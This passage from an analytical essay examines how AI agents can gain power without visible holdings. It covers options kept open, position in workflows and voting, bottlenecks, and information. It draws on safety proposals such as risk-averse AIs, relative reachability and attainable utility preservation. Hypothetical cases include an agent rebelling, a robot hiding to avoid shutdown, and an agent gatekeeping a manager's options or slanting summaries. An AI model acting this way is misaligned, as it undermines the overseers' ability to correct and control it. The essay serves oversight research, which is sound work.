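A plan can consume a great deal without holding much at once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which an agent can burn a bit in one region for a unit of energy and spend that unit to change a bit in another. If the agent cares about the other regions, and they offer enough bits worth changing, it burns all or all but one of the bits in a region it is indifferent to. It could do this without ever holding more than one unit of energy, by spending each unit on the step after it gains it. A penalty on the stock of energy would stay small while the agent burned nearly everything in the region. Counting the total energy the agent spends would catch this, and in practice an auditor can read spending from the same records as balances.

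The best practical argument for the penalty is probably that holdings are easy to audit. A penalty on holdings can reliably remove idle servers and forgotten accounts, but it limits what a capable agent could do much less reliably.

### Risk aversion in resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, also treats resources as the quantity that matters, but does not penalize holding them. It proposes training AI systems so that each additional dollar or unit of compute adds less utility than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over a coin flip for $100. If its goals turned out to be bad, developers could pay it to cooperate, because it would prefer a small payment it trusted them to make over a gamble on seizing power.

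The recommended utility function is *u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*), where *w* is wealth and *α* sets how risk-averse the system is. Suppose *α* is 0.01 per dollar, and the system thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and developers have a 51 percent chance of honoring an offer of payment. Utility never exceeds 1, so even a prize as large as the universe has an expected utility of at most 0.5. An offer of about 394 dollars has an expected utility slightly above 0.5. Paid as a stream, that offer would be roughly 10 cents a day.

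This proposal uses resources differently from the penalty, because a risk-averse system still prefers more resources to fewer. Forethought grants that a system with no interest in acquiring resources would plausibly be better, but doubts that developers could easily train one, since resources help with almost any goal and with many training tasks. The proposal shares the penalty's main practical advantage, which is that correct behavior is easier to check. A trainer can calculate which of two gambles the utility function favors, but would find it hard to judge whether a system followed instructions across millions of lines of code.

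The proposal defines wealth as net worth plus the present value of future payments, so it includes money promised to the system, which a bank balance would leave out. An undrawn credit line adds nothing to this total, and neither does a position that other people's work passes through, unless somebody puts a price on it. The argument accounts for latent power when it turns into resources, as when a successful rebellion brings in a large sum.

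If a system has an extra 1,000 dollars available whatever it chooses, the exponential term in its utility function shrinks by the same factor for every option, so the ranking of the options does not change. Trainers therefore do not need to know how much the system already has, provided those resources are equally available under every option. A credit line that the system would lose by rebelling does not meet this condition.

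Latent power causes more trouble by changing the odds of a successful rebellion. A deal is possible only if the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Suppose the chance of payment is 51 percent, and an unused permission raises the chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 52 percent. Then no payment is large enough, even though the system's wealth has not changed. Forethought accepts that the approach would not restrain a system confident of winning, and intends it for earlier, weaker systems. But developers need to estimate what a system could do to know which kind they have, and they can't get that estimate from its wealth.

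### Whether agents substitute in practice

The closest experiment tested this proposal rather than a penalty on holdings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained four models from the Qwen and Gemma families to respond as though their instructions always included a short description of a risk-averse character. In one of the descriptions used, money, compute and other assets had steeply diminishing value for the character. The models became more risk-averse. In the Gemma models, this preference carried over strongly to gambles over hours of computing time and more weakly to gambles over lives saved or a user's money.

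The researchers also gave the models questionnaires about other dispositions. Answers about power-seeking changed only modestly and answers about wealth-seeking barely changed, while all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If the training had pushed the models from wealth toward other kinds of power, we would expect interest in wealth to fall and interest in power to rise. Dhoot and colleagues did not find that pattern, but their experiment was not designed to produce it. The training did not penalize holding resources, and a model's answers about power are weak evidence of how it would act if it could gain the same ability with a smaller penalty.

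A search found no experiments in which a penalty on holdings moved a trained agent toward power it did not hold. The substitution effect has therefore been derived but not yet observed. It assumes that an agent notices the arrangement with the lower penalty and takes it, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether a trained system acts on an incentive in a model is a separate empirical question. An agent trained by trial and error might never discover the reservation. A language-model agent seems more likely to find it, because its training text contains many examples of people renting, borrowing and reserving things to avoid the cost of owning them.

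A direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could train agents in an environment where they can hold servers or reserve them, and raise *λ* in stages, recording at each stage what the agents hold and the range of surprise tasks they could complete at short notice. If agents switch from holding servers to reserving them, holdings should drop sharply near the *λ* at which the two options reduce the agents' reward equally, while performance on the surprise tasks stays level. If both fall together, either the agents failed to find the option to reserve or they did not value the ability enough to reserve servers.

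## Options kept open without holding anything

An agent that reserves servers has a contract, which a designer could add to the list of holdings. But an agent can also have power just because it has not yet chosen. Suppose a firm's agent has no money, accounts or servers, and has to pick a web host. Ten hosts have made offers, and at the next step the agent must permanently accept one.

### Power with zero holdings

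This case can be modeled by treating each contract as a state that the agent can enter in one step and never leave. Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the agent's POWER with *n* offers is the expected value of the highest of *n* draws. On average, the draws divide the interval into *n* + 1 equal gaps, and the highest lies one gap below 1, so POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), the same as on a free computer with *n* programs.

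| Open offers | Holdings | Penalty on holdings | POWER before signing | POWER after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The table shows the holdings and penalty before signing. If the designer counts accounts, signing raises the penalty because the agent now has an account with the host. But signing also lowers the agent's POWER, from 0.91 to 0.5 if it had ten offers.

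If every goal rewards the ten hosts equally, as with the sheep-counting states of Dreamland, POWER is only 1/2.

### Option value in economics

Economists began to put a value on this kind of freedom in the 1970s, when they studied decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, in which case an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry argued that planners who replace uncertain figures with averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral about risk.

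The basic model has two periods, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it. A landowner can develop a tract now, which is irreversible, or preserve it and decide again in the second period. By then the owner will know the benefits of both choices. The option value is:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E is the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect from choosing after learning the facts, and the second is what they can expect from choosing on today's averages. The difference doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, and it is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn.

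Suppose an irreversible project will gain 100 or lose 80 with equal probability. Committing now is worth 50 − 40 = 10. If the agent waits one period, it will learn which outcome to expect and commit only if that outcome is a gain. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1/2 × 100) = 45. Keeping the choice open therefore adds 35.

The option value of 35 is the net gain from waiting over the best commitment available now, which is the sense that matters here. Economists also use the term for a slightly different quantity, the value of learning to an agent that has already decided to wait. Without learning, that agent would go ahead in the second period for an expected 0.9 × 10 = 9, so learning is worth 45 − 9 = 36. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how the two quantities differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent.

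An agent gains nothing by waiting if it will learn nothing. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, accordingly lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for this kind of option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In between are cases where the news is only partly reliable:

| How often the news is right | Value of waiting | Option value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (no better than chance) | 9 | 0 |
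| 60 percent | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| 80 percent | 28.8 | 18.8 |
| 100 percent | 45 | 35 |

At 80 percent, for example, good news raises the expected gain from 10 to 64. The agent receives good news half the time and drops the project otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 1/2 × 64 = 28.8. Here the news arrives without any effort by the agent, though an agent might also seek it out.

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to how much information a decision maker expects to receive. They mention that one can stay flexible by holding liquid assets such as cash or by delaying an irreversible investment. A penalty on money held applies to the cash but not to the delay.

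A penalty on held resources can even make delay more attractive. Suppose the project requires holding equipment, which adds a total penalty of 5 points. Committing now is then worth 5, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 1/2 × 95 = 42.75. The advantage of waiting rises from 35 to 37.75, mainly because an agent that waits never incurs the penalty on a bad project.

### Uncertainty about goals

In these examples the decision maker knows what it wants and is uncertain about the world. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set of options, knowing that they will later pick one option from it. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains. A person with fixed, known tastes would value two hosts together no more than the better one alone. Kreps allows the pair to be strictly better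 than either, and shows that uncertainty about one's own future tastes can explain such choices.

POWER has the same structure, with uncertainty about the goal in place of uncertainty about tastes. Someone who had to sign with one of the ten hosts before knowing the goal could expect a reward of 1/2, whichever host they chose, compared with 10/11 if they could sign after learning it. The difference, about 0.41, corresponds to the landowner's option value.

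This value exists only if somebody does not yet know the goal. An agent that knows its goal exactly and faces no surprises gains nothing from the nine offers it will refuse. The offers still matter to an overseer who is unsure of the agent's goal.

### How banks count an undrawn credit line

Bank regulators have long had to count credit that borrowers have not yet used. When a bank grants a credit line, it may have to lend the money later, though its balance sheet shows no loan yet. Under the international standards of the Basel Committee (2025), the bank multiplies the undrawn amount by a credit conversion factor. It then counts the result as an exposure, an amount it could lose if the borrower fails to repay, and weights it for risk to calculate how much capital it needs.

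| The bank's promise | Conversion factor | What 10,000 dollars counts as |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment it can cancel at any time without notice | 10% | 1,000 |
| A short-term letter of credit backed by a shipment of goods | 20% | 2,000 |
| Most other commitments | 40% | 4,000 |
| A performance bond or bid bond | 50% | 5,000 |
| A general guarantee of somebody's debt | 100% | 10,000 |

The purchasing agent's unused line of 10,000 dollars would count as 1,000 dollars if the bank could cancel it at will and 4,000 dollars if it could not. For a promise to make another promise, the bank applies the lower of the two promises' factors. For example, a commitment to issue a guarantee counts at 10 percent if the bank can cancel it at will, though the guarantee itself would count at 100 percent. National authorities may exempt some business arrangements if the bank charges no fee, the client must apply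 for each drawdown, and the bank checks the client's creditworthiness each time and remains free to refuse.

A designer could use this method in an agent's penalty. With a factor of 40 percent, the ten reserved servers in the earlier example would count as four held servers. At *λ* = 0.05 over 20 steps, that adds a penalty of 4 points to the fee of 2, so the agent loses 6 points by keeping the ability. It would still lose more by holding the servers (10 points), but an agent that valued the ability at 5 points would now give it up.

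The method needs both contracts that state an amount and a way to sort those contracts by how likely they are to be drawn. Sorting takes work even when the contracts are written. The Basel Committee tells national supervisors to consider what might prevent a bank from cancelling a line in practice, and to apply a higher factor where appropriate. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) has drafted detailed criteria for sorting contracts and for judging what might prevent cancellation. It proposes to sort contracts by features such as their financial covenants, which are conditions on the borrower's finances, and whether some event unrelated to credit must happen before the bank is exposed.

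Many of an agent's options, such as an unused permission or a password a colleague would lend, have no such contract. The ten hosting offers have prices, but these shouldn't be added up because the agent can accept only one offer.

A bank's conversion factor reflects the risk that a promise will turn into a loan, whereas an agent's power depends on what it could do if it tried. A 10,000-dollar credit line that the bank can cancel at will counts at only 10 percent, but the agent may be able to draw the full amount before the bank cancels it. A cautious overseer should probably set the factor close to 100 percent for options that an agent can use faster than anyone can withdraw them.

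### Caution and accumulation

Keeping options open is often harmless, and sometimes it is what a careful agent should do. This is an objection to penalizing open options directly, which a designer who could count them might want to do. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. Breaking the vase is irreversible, and walking around it takes only a little longer.

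Their measure, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for losing options. It compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state with how easily it could have done so from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss across all states, and gains don't reduce it. Relative reachability would penalize the agent for signing with one host because that puts the other nine contracts out of reach, while a penalty on POWER would encourage it to sign.

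Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) explain in *Conservative Agency* why preserving options can be cautious. Designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has yet specified it. In their small simulated environments, preserving the ability to pursue as few as five randomly generated goals was enough to discourage harmful side effects.

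A penalty on open options would discourage this kind of caution. In the project example, an agent penalized by more than 35 points for waiting would commit at once, with an even chance of losing 80.

An agent can also keep options open by interfering with people. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer return to the starting state. Agents penalized for departing from that state took the dish off the belt, although this did nothing for their task. The incentive disappears if the penalty instead compares the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

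Shutdown is a harder case because a measure that penalizes only losses does not discourage a robot from avoiding it. If a robot predicts that its operators will turn it off and hides in the factory, it has more options than if it had done nothing. *Conservative Agency* therefore penalizes gains in attainable value as well as losses, an approach called attainable utility preservation. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, notes that this approach gives an agent an incentive not to amass power or improve itself.

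Penalizing change in both directions is better than penalizing a count, but it discourages an agent from gathering new offers even when the user wants them. It also lets an agent that starts with ten open offers keep them for as long as they last, because doing nothing isn't penalized. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the approach by allowing any scoring function in place of attainable values. It also adjusts the penalty's strength during use, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur. Somebody still has to choose a scoring function that separates careful waiting from accumulating power.

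Counting only the agent's own options cannot distinguish between two cases. In the first, the firm's manager can accept any of the ten hosting offers, and the agent is waiting for the manager to decide. The agent and the manager each have a POWER of 0.91. In the second, the agent has had the offers sent to an account that only it can open, leaving the manager with only the current host. The agent's POWER is still 0.91, but the manager's is 0.5.

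It also matters whether the agent gained its options by taking them from the manager. If the hosts would have written to the manager anyway, the agent's arrangement reduced the manager's POWER by 0.41. If the hosts made their offers only because the agent asked, the manager is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, though the agent may still have more power than the firm intended. In the shutdown case, the robot keeps its options by taking away its operators' ability to correct it.

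Some recent work focuses on people's options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) applies the same definition of power to humans and proposes an agent that tries to increase this power, aggregated across people and over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) seeks an aggregate that treats people fairly. The agent doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals, but it needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal and of how the environment works. Errors in either part could lead it to credit people with options they couldn't use.

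Measuring only the user's options would also miss harm to others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows how an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. It looks for actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment, compared with what a reference assistant would achieve, while lowering the bystander's. An agent might do this by reserving every remaining place at the ten hosts, which would give its own firm more choice and a competing firm less.

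An overseer may be able to find out some of the relevant facts without calculating anyone's power. For the hosting offers, the manager can check who can accept them and who can withdraw the agent's authority to sign. Neither check reveals why the agent is waiting, but the reason matters less if the manager can sign without the agent.

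## Advantages that come from position

If a firm's manager cannot sign without an agent, the agent has power over the firm regardless of the agent's account balance. This power comes from the agent's position relative to other people, so it can grow when they leave or change their habits, even if the agent does nothing. Voting is the clearest case, because an agent's holdings are the number of votes it has, and the rules are exact enough to calculate its power.

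### Votes held and votes that decide

Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. A and B can pass it with 99 votes, and A and C can pass it with exactly 51, but in either case it fails if one of the two withdraws. If all three vote for it, only A's withdrawal would defeat it. B and C can't pass it without A because they have only 50 votes between them.

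A is therefore critical in three winning coalitions, and B and C are critical in one each. The Banzhaf index divides each voter's count by the total of five, which gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each matters only as a partner for A, and A needs just one partner.

In *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) interpret the count as a measure of how often a voter decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. A does so three times in four, and B and C each do so one time in four. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, adds voters to a coalition in random order and measures how often each voter makes it a winning one. It gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each, so B and C are equal on that measure too.

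The coin-toss version is also an average of attainable value. Suppose a voter gets a reward of 1 for the result it wants and 0 otherwise, and is equally likely to want the motion to pass or fail. A can then expect 7/8, B and C can each expect 5/8, and a voter whose vote never matters can expect 1/2.

Small changes in votes or rules can have large effects on power:

| Votes of A, B and C | Votes needed | Who can pass a motion | Chance of deciding the result | Banzhaf index |
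|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 51 | A with either partner | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 49, 48, 3 | 51 | Any two | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 51, 48, 1 | 51 | A alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 52 | A and B together | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

In the second row, an example from HKUST lecture notes, all three voters have equal power although A still has 16 times as many votes as C. In the third row, A gains one vote from B, which gives A all the power. In the last row, nobody's votes change, but raising the quota by one leaves C with no power and makes B as powerful as A.

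Real assemblies show the same effects. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* gives the example of a Scottish Parliament in which five parties held 47, 46, 17, 16 and 2 seats, with 65 needed for a majority. The Liberal Democrats, with 16 seats, and the Greens, with 2, had the same power index, 3/27. De Raaij and colleagues describe the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers, where a resolution needed 12 votes. Five countries had 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 votes, and Luxembourg had one vote but no power. It could have decided the result only if the others had cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

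This distinction became part of New York State law in 1967, when the state's Court of Appeals ruled that a county representative's power to affect legislation, and not just the number of votes, must roughly correspond to population. But de Raaij and colleagues found that, for votes requiring a three-quarters majority in Ontario County, matching power to population gave the town of Victor 26.5 percent of the votes for 14.1 percent of the people, enough to block any such measure by itself.

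They trace this to the coin tosses, which rarely produce a three-quarters majority, so the index depends on situations that are very unlikely under the model. They propose assuming instead that each voter says yes with a probability equal to the quota. Any such index depends on an assumption about how other people behave, so an overseer who is worried about obstruction should check separately whether an agent can block a decision alone.

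### Bottlenecks and brokers

In a decision process, a bottleneck is a state that an agent must pass through to get from one part of the environment to another. Turner and colleagues cite 2002 work by Menache and colleagues on finding bottlenecks and steering toward them, since they are useful for many goals. However, occupying a bottleneck adds very little to an agent's POWER.

Suppose a robot can stay in any of five places: an office, a doorway and three rooms beyond it. From the doorway it can reach each of the other four in one step, so with independent uniform rewards its POWER there is 5/6. From any other place it can return to the doorway in one step, so at *γ* = 0.99 its POWER in those places is at most 0.01 lower.

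If a manager is in the office and the doorway is clear, the manager's POWER is also within 0.01 of 5/6. If the robot stays in the doorway and lets nobody pass, the manager can only remain in the office, and the manager's POWER falls to 1/2. The robot's own POWER is 5/6 in both cases, so calculating it alone misses the effect of the bottleneck.

A broker in a social network connects people who have no other link to each other. The sociologist Ronald Burt, in *Structural Holes* (1992), named the gaps between such people structural holes and argued that a broker can profit from bridging one, for example by playing the two sides against each other. The broker does not need to own anything that either side wants.

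A broker's power depends on how badly the two sides need the connection. Emerson (1962) built a general theory on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He argued that power is a property of a relation, so "X has power" is meaningless unless we specify over whom. In his theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

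Emerson left wealth and other possessions out of his theory because their relevance varies so much between relations. He also defined A's power over B as a potential, meaning the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. This power shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse.

### Bargaining in networks

In the 1970s Emerson and Karen Cook tested the theory by having people bargain in small laboratory networks. People whose partners had poor alternatives tended to get better terms. Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010), in *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, ran a much larger experiment in which 36 people in a network each bargained with their immediate neighbors. Each link was worth 2 dollars if the two players agreed within 60 seconds on how to split the money, and nothing otherwise. Players could close only a limited number of deals. The researchers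 ran 18 combinations of networks and limits three times each, for 54 games.

Nobody started a game with money, so a penalty on money held would have been zero for every player. Yet players with more neighbors tended to have more bargaining power. A higher limit on the number of deals a player could close tended to reduce that power, probably because the neighbors of a player who can close only one deal compete to avoid being left with nothing.

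Competition that players could not see also affected them. In one network, two groups of players had the same number of neighbors, and those neighbors had the same number of neighbors, so players could not tell the two positions apart from what their screens showed. The two groups still struck different bargains. Across the experiments, players did better when their neighbors' other partners had many links. This fits Emerson's theory, because those other partners could drive a hard bargain, which made them poor alternatives for the neighbors. An agent could therefore gain an advantage from its position without knowing it had one.

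The advantages were smaller than some theories predict. One standard model predicts that a player whose neighbors include two people with no other partner will get nearly the whole 2 dollars, because those two will underbid each other. The participants rarely closed such lopsided deals, and they split more than a third of all deals equally. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to an aversion to inequality. The experiment measured the terms people obtained, so it may understate what their positions would have allowed them to demand. It is unclear whether artificial agents would show the same restraint. People may also use a strong position less when they exchange favors than when they negotiate binding agreements. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted this difference, and a laboratory experiment partly supported it.

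### Position in a firm's workflow

A deployed agent can gain the same kind of advantage through ordinary office arrangements. Suppose an agent and a finance manager can each approve large payments. The manager leaves and nobody takes over the role, so every large payment now needs the agent's approval. A designer who counts permissions would miss this change, because the agent has the same single permission to approve payments before and after the manager leaves.

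Suppose an agent reads 40 grant applications and writes a one-page summary for a committee. At first the members also read the applications, but after a few months they read only the summary. The agent has no vote, but an application it leaves out has almost no chance of being funded. The agent has gained influence without any change in its holdings, and the only trace may be in a log showing that the members have stopped opening the files.

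A third agent does a firm's bookkeeping for 1,000 dollars a month, and the firm gradually builds its other software around it. A rival offers the same service at the same monthly price, but switching would now cost the firm 12,000 dollars. If the firm plans two years ahead, the agent's supplier could charge up to 1,500 dollars a month before switching became cheaper. The supplier's income rises only if it raises the price.

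| What happens | Entry that changes in the agent's ledger |
|---|---|
| The other approver leaves | None |
| The committee stops reading the applications | None |
| Replacing the bookkeeping agent becomes expensive | None until the supplier raises the price |

Emerson's theory suggests several ways to make this relation more balanced. The firm could reduce its own dependence by needing the service less or keeping a second supplier ready. It could also increase the supplier's dependence by making the supplier value its business more, or by joining with other customers so that the supplier has fewer alternatives to them. None of these steps requires taking away anything the agent holds.

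Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that would register the first case. They give the example of an assembly line, which is more efficient than agents working separately but stops if any one agent fails. They define one agent's power over another as the reward the second would expect to lose if the first acted to harm it as much as possible for one step. If the sole approver could cost the firm 2,000 dollars in late fees by withholding approval for a day, its power over the firm would be 2,000 dollars. If a colleague would approve the same payments that day, its power would be zero.

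They then train agents to maximize task reward minus *λ* times the power that others have over them. In one of their games, a player can choose an action worth 3 points that an opponent could reduce to 0, or a safe action worth 2. The player prefers the safe action when *λ* is above 1/3, because 3 − 3*λ* is then less than 2. In experiments based on the video game Overcooked, agents trained with this objective gave others less power over them and avoided catastrophic losses when another agent misbehaved.

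The measure can miss an agent that slants its summaries slightly over many months, because each step may do little harm. It is also relative, so it assigns an agent no power over another if all the first agent's available actions are equally harmful to the second. But unlike a count of an agent's holdings, it does penalize an arrangement that leaves everyone dependent on that agent.

### When others respond

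Single-agent POWER treats people as part of the environment. The rule that gives the probability of each next state can include how they react to the agent's actions, but the rule stays the same whichever policy the agent adopts. Real people learn and adapt. If staff notice that an agent approves every invoice under 100 dollars without checking, some may start splitting larger invoices. If an agent withholds payments for a week, the manager will probably give the job to someone else. In a model that leaves out this response, the agent could block payments forever.

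*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends the definition to games with several players. A player's POWER becomes its average attainable value given the other players' strategies, so it changes when those strategies do. The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Their combined POWER is never less than that total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

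For example, suppose an auditor checks one of two accounts each week and an embezzler steals through one of them. The auditor scores 1 if both choose the same account, and the embezzler scores 1 otherwise.

| Auditor's strategy | Embezzler's strategy | Auditor's POWER | Embezzler's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks the first account | Always uses the first account | 1 | 1 | 2 |
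| Tosses a coin | Always uses the first account | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, the auditor catches the embezzler every week, but the embezzler could escape every week by switching accounts. The total exceeds 1 because each player gains power when the other is predictable. As both improve, these opportunities disappear and the total falls to 1. An overseer can therefore reduce an agent's power to evade checks by randomizing which records to check, without changing what anybody holds.

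The result covers only games in which the players' interests are completely opposed, which is seldom true of a firm and its software. Stavrianos suspects, but does not prove, that players with identical rewards can each have as much POWER as if they chose everyone's actions.

### When one party's gain is another's loss

A good is rivalrous if one person's having it leaves less for others. Tarsney argues that power, in his sense, need not be rivalrous. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend could bring about any possible order, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. They no longer all have this power if they want different toppings and refuse to defer, because one friend can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others cannot prevent it.

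If either the agent or the manager can approve a payment alone, each can make any payment and neither can block the other's. If both must approve, each can block any payment, but neither can make one alone. The agent's power to make a payment is therefore compatible with the manager's power to make the same payment, but not with the manager's power to prevent it. This conflict has no effect as long as they agree about every payment, and an overseer might not notice it until they first disagree.

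Some measures make power look more rivalrous than it is. Banzhaf indices always add up to 1, so one voter's index can rise only if another's falls, but voters' chances of deciding the result need not have a fixed total. If shareholders A, B and C go from holding 50, 49 and 1 votes to holding 49, 48 and 3, A's chance falls by 1/4 while B's and C's each rise by 1/4, so the total rises from 5/4 to 3/2. When a measure counts only shares of power, people's scores can fall because an agent has gained power, even if they can still do everything they could before.

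## Information as a source of power

An agent that summarizes grant applications for a committee learns what is in them. If the committee gives the job to somebody else, the agent loses its position but may keep the knowledge. A count of its money, accounts and permissions would not include that knowledge, even though it can greatly increase what the agent is able to do.

### Two doors

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an agent may open only one. Without information, every strategy wins with probability 1/2, whether the agent always opens the left door or tosses a coin. If the agent receives a signal that points to the correct door 80 percent of the time, it can follow the signal and win with probability 0.8. If it knows where the prize is, it can win for certain.

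The agent can also use what it knows to avoid the prize. By choosing how often to follow the 80 percent signal, it can produce any winning probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and with full knowledge it can produce any from 0 to 1. In Tarsney's terms, full knowledge widens the set of attainable lotteries from a single point to the whole range, while the agent's holdings stay the same.

The point 1/2 lies strictly inside each of the wider ranges, so the signal gives the agent more power by interiority. An agent that wants only the prize would accept up to a 37.5 percent chance of losing its turn to get the 80 percent signal, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

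### Good's theorem and Blackwell's ordering

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that chooses without learning averages each action's utility over the possible results and picks the action with the highest average. An agent that learns first picks the best action for each result, so its expected utility is the average of those maxima. This is at least as high as the first agent's expected utility, because the maximum of the averages can never exceed the average of the maxima. In the two-door example, each action has an expected utility of 1/2 without the signal, but the best action after the signal has an expected utility of 0.8, whichever door the signal points to.

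Good was not the first to find this result. Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

Information has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose the agent knows that the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.9. If the 80 percent signal points to the right door, the probability of the left door falls only to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so the agent opens the left door anyway. The signal therefore has no value to an agent that wants the prize, though a signal that was always right would raise its chance of winning from 0.9 to 1.

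Good's theorem compares having information with not having it, while David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, compares two sources of information. As Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) restate Blackwell's theorem in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if somebody with the first source could imitate the second by garbling the first source's signals, which means adding random noise to them. For example, somebody who knows where the prize is can imitate the 80 percent signal by naming the wrong door one time in five, but nobody can turn the 80 percent signal into certainty by adding noise.

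Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of sources unranked, just as Tarsney's relations leave many positions unranked. Suppose another source always points left if the prize is on the left, but points right only half the time if the prize is on the right. It is correct 75 percent of the time, so an agent that has to open a door would prefer the 80 percent signal.

Now suppose the agent may walk away, gains 1 point for opening the correct door, and loses 10 for opening the wrong one. With the 80 percent signal, opening the indicated door has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 points, so the agent walks away and gains nothing. The other source points to the right-hand door a quarter of the time and is always correct when it does. The agent can open the right-hand door in those cases and walk away otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.25 points.

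The value of information depends on the decisions it can affect. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines this value relative to a decision problem. As its title suggests, a fact is worth at least as much to an agent that can use it in ten kinds of task as it would be if the agent could use it in only one of them.

### When information has a cost or others react to it

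Good's theorem assumes that information is free, that obtaining it changes nothing relevant, and that the agent will respond to it rationally. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. An agent that tests a single-use login code makes the same mistake, because the test uses up the code.

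If the information has a price, the agent has to weigh it against the gain. When winning is worth 10 points, the 80 percent signal is worth 3 and certainty is worth 5. But a stock-based penalty on cash makes buying information more attractive. Suppose each dollar left at the end of a task adds 0.1 points to the agent's reward, the penalty is 0.005 points per dollar at each step, and 20 steps remain. If the agent spends a dollar now, it loses 0.1 points of reward and avoids 0.1 points of penalty. It can therefore buy useful information with no net loss of points, which increases its power while reducing its holdings.

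Other people's reactions can make even free information harmful to whoever has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two manufacturers that choose how much of the same product to make. In a simple version, production is free and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one of them, the follower, can see the other's choice before making its own, the leader makes 6 units because it knows the follower will respond by making only 3. The leader then earns 18 and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than when neither could see the other's choice.

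The follower loses because the leader knows that the follower will look. If the follower looked in secret, the leader would still make 4 units and the follower would still earn 16. Secret knowledge usually avoids this drawback, so overseers have a reason to worry more about what an agent has learned without anyone noticing.

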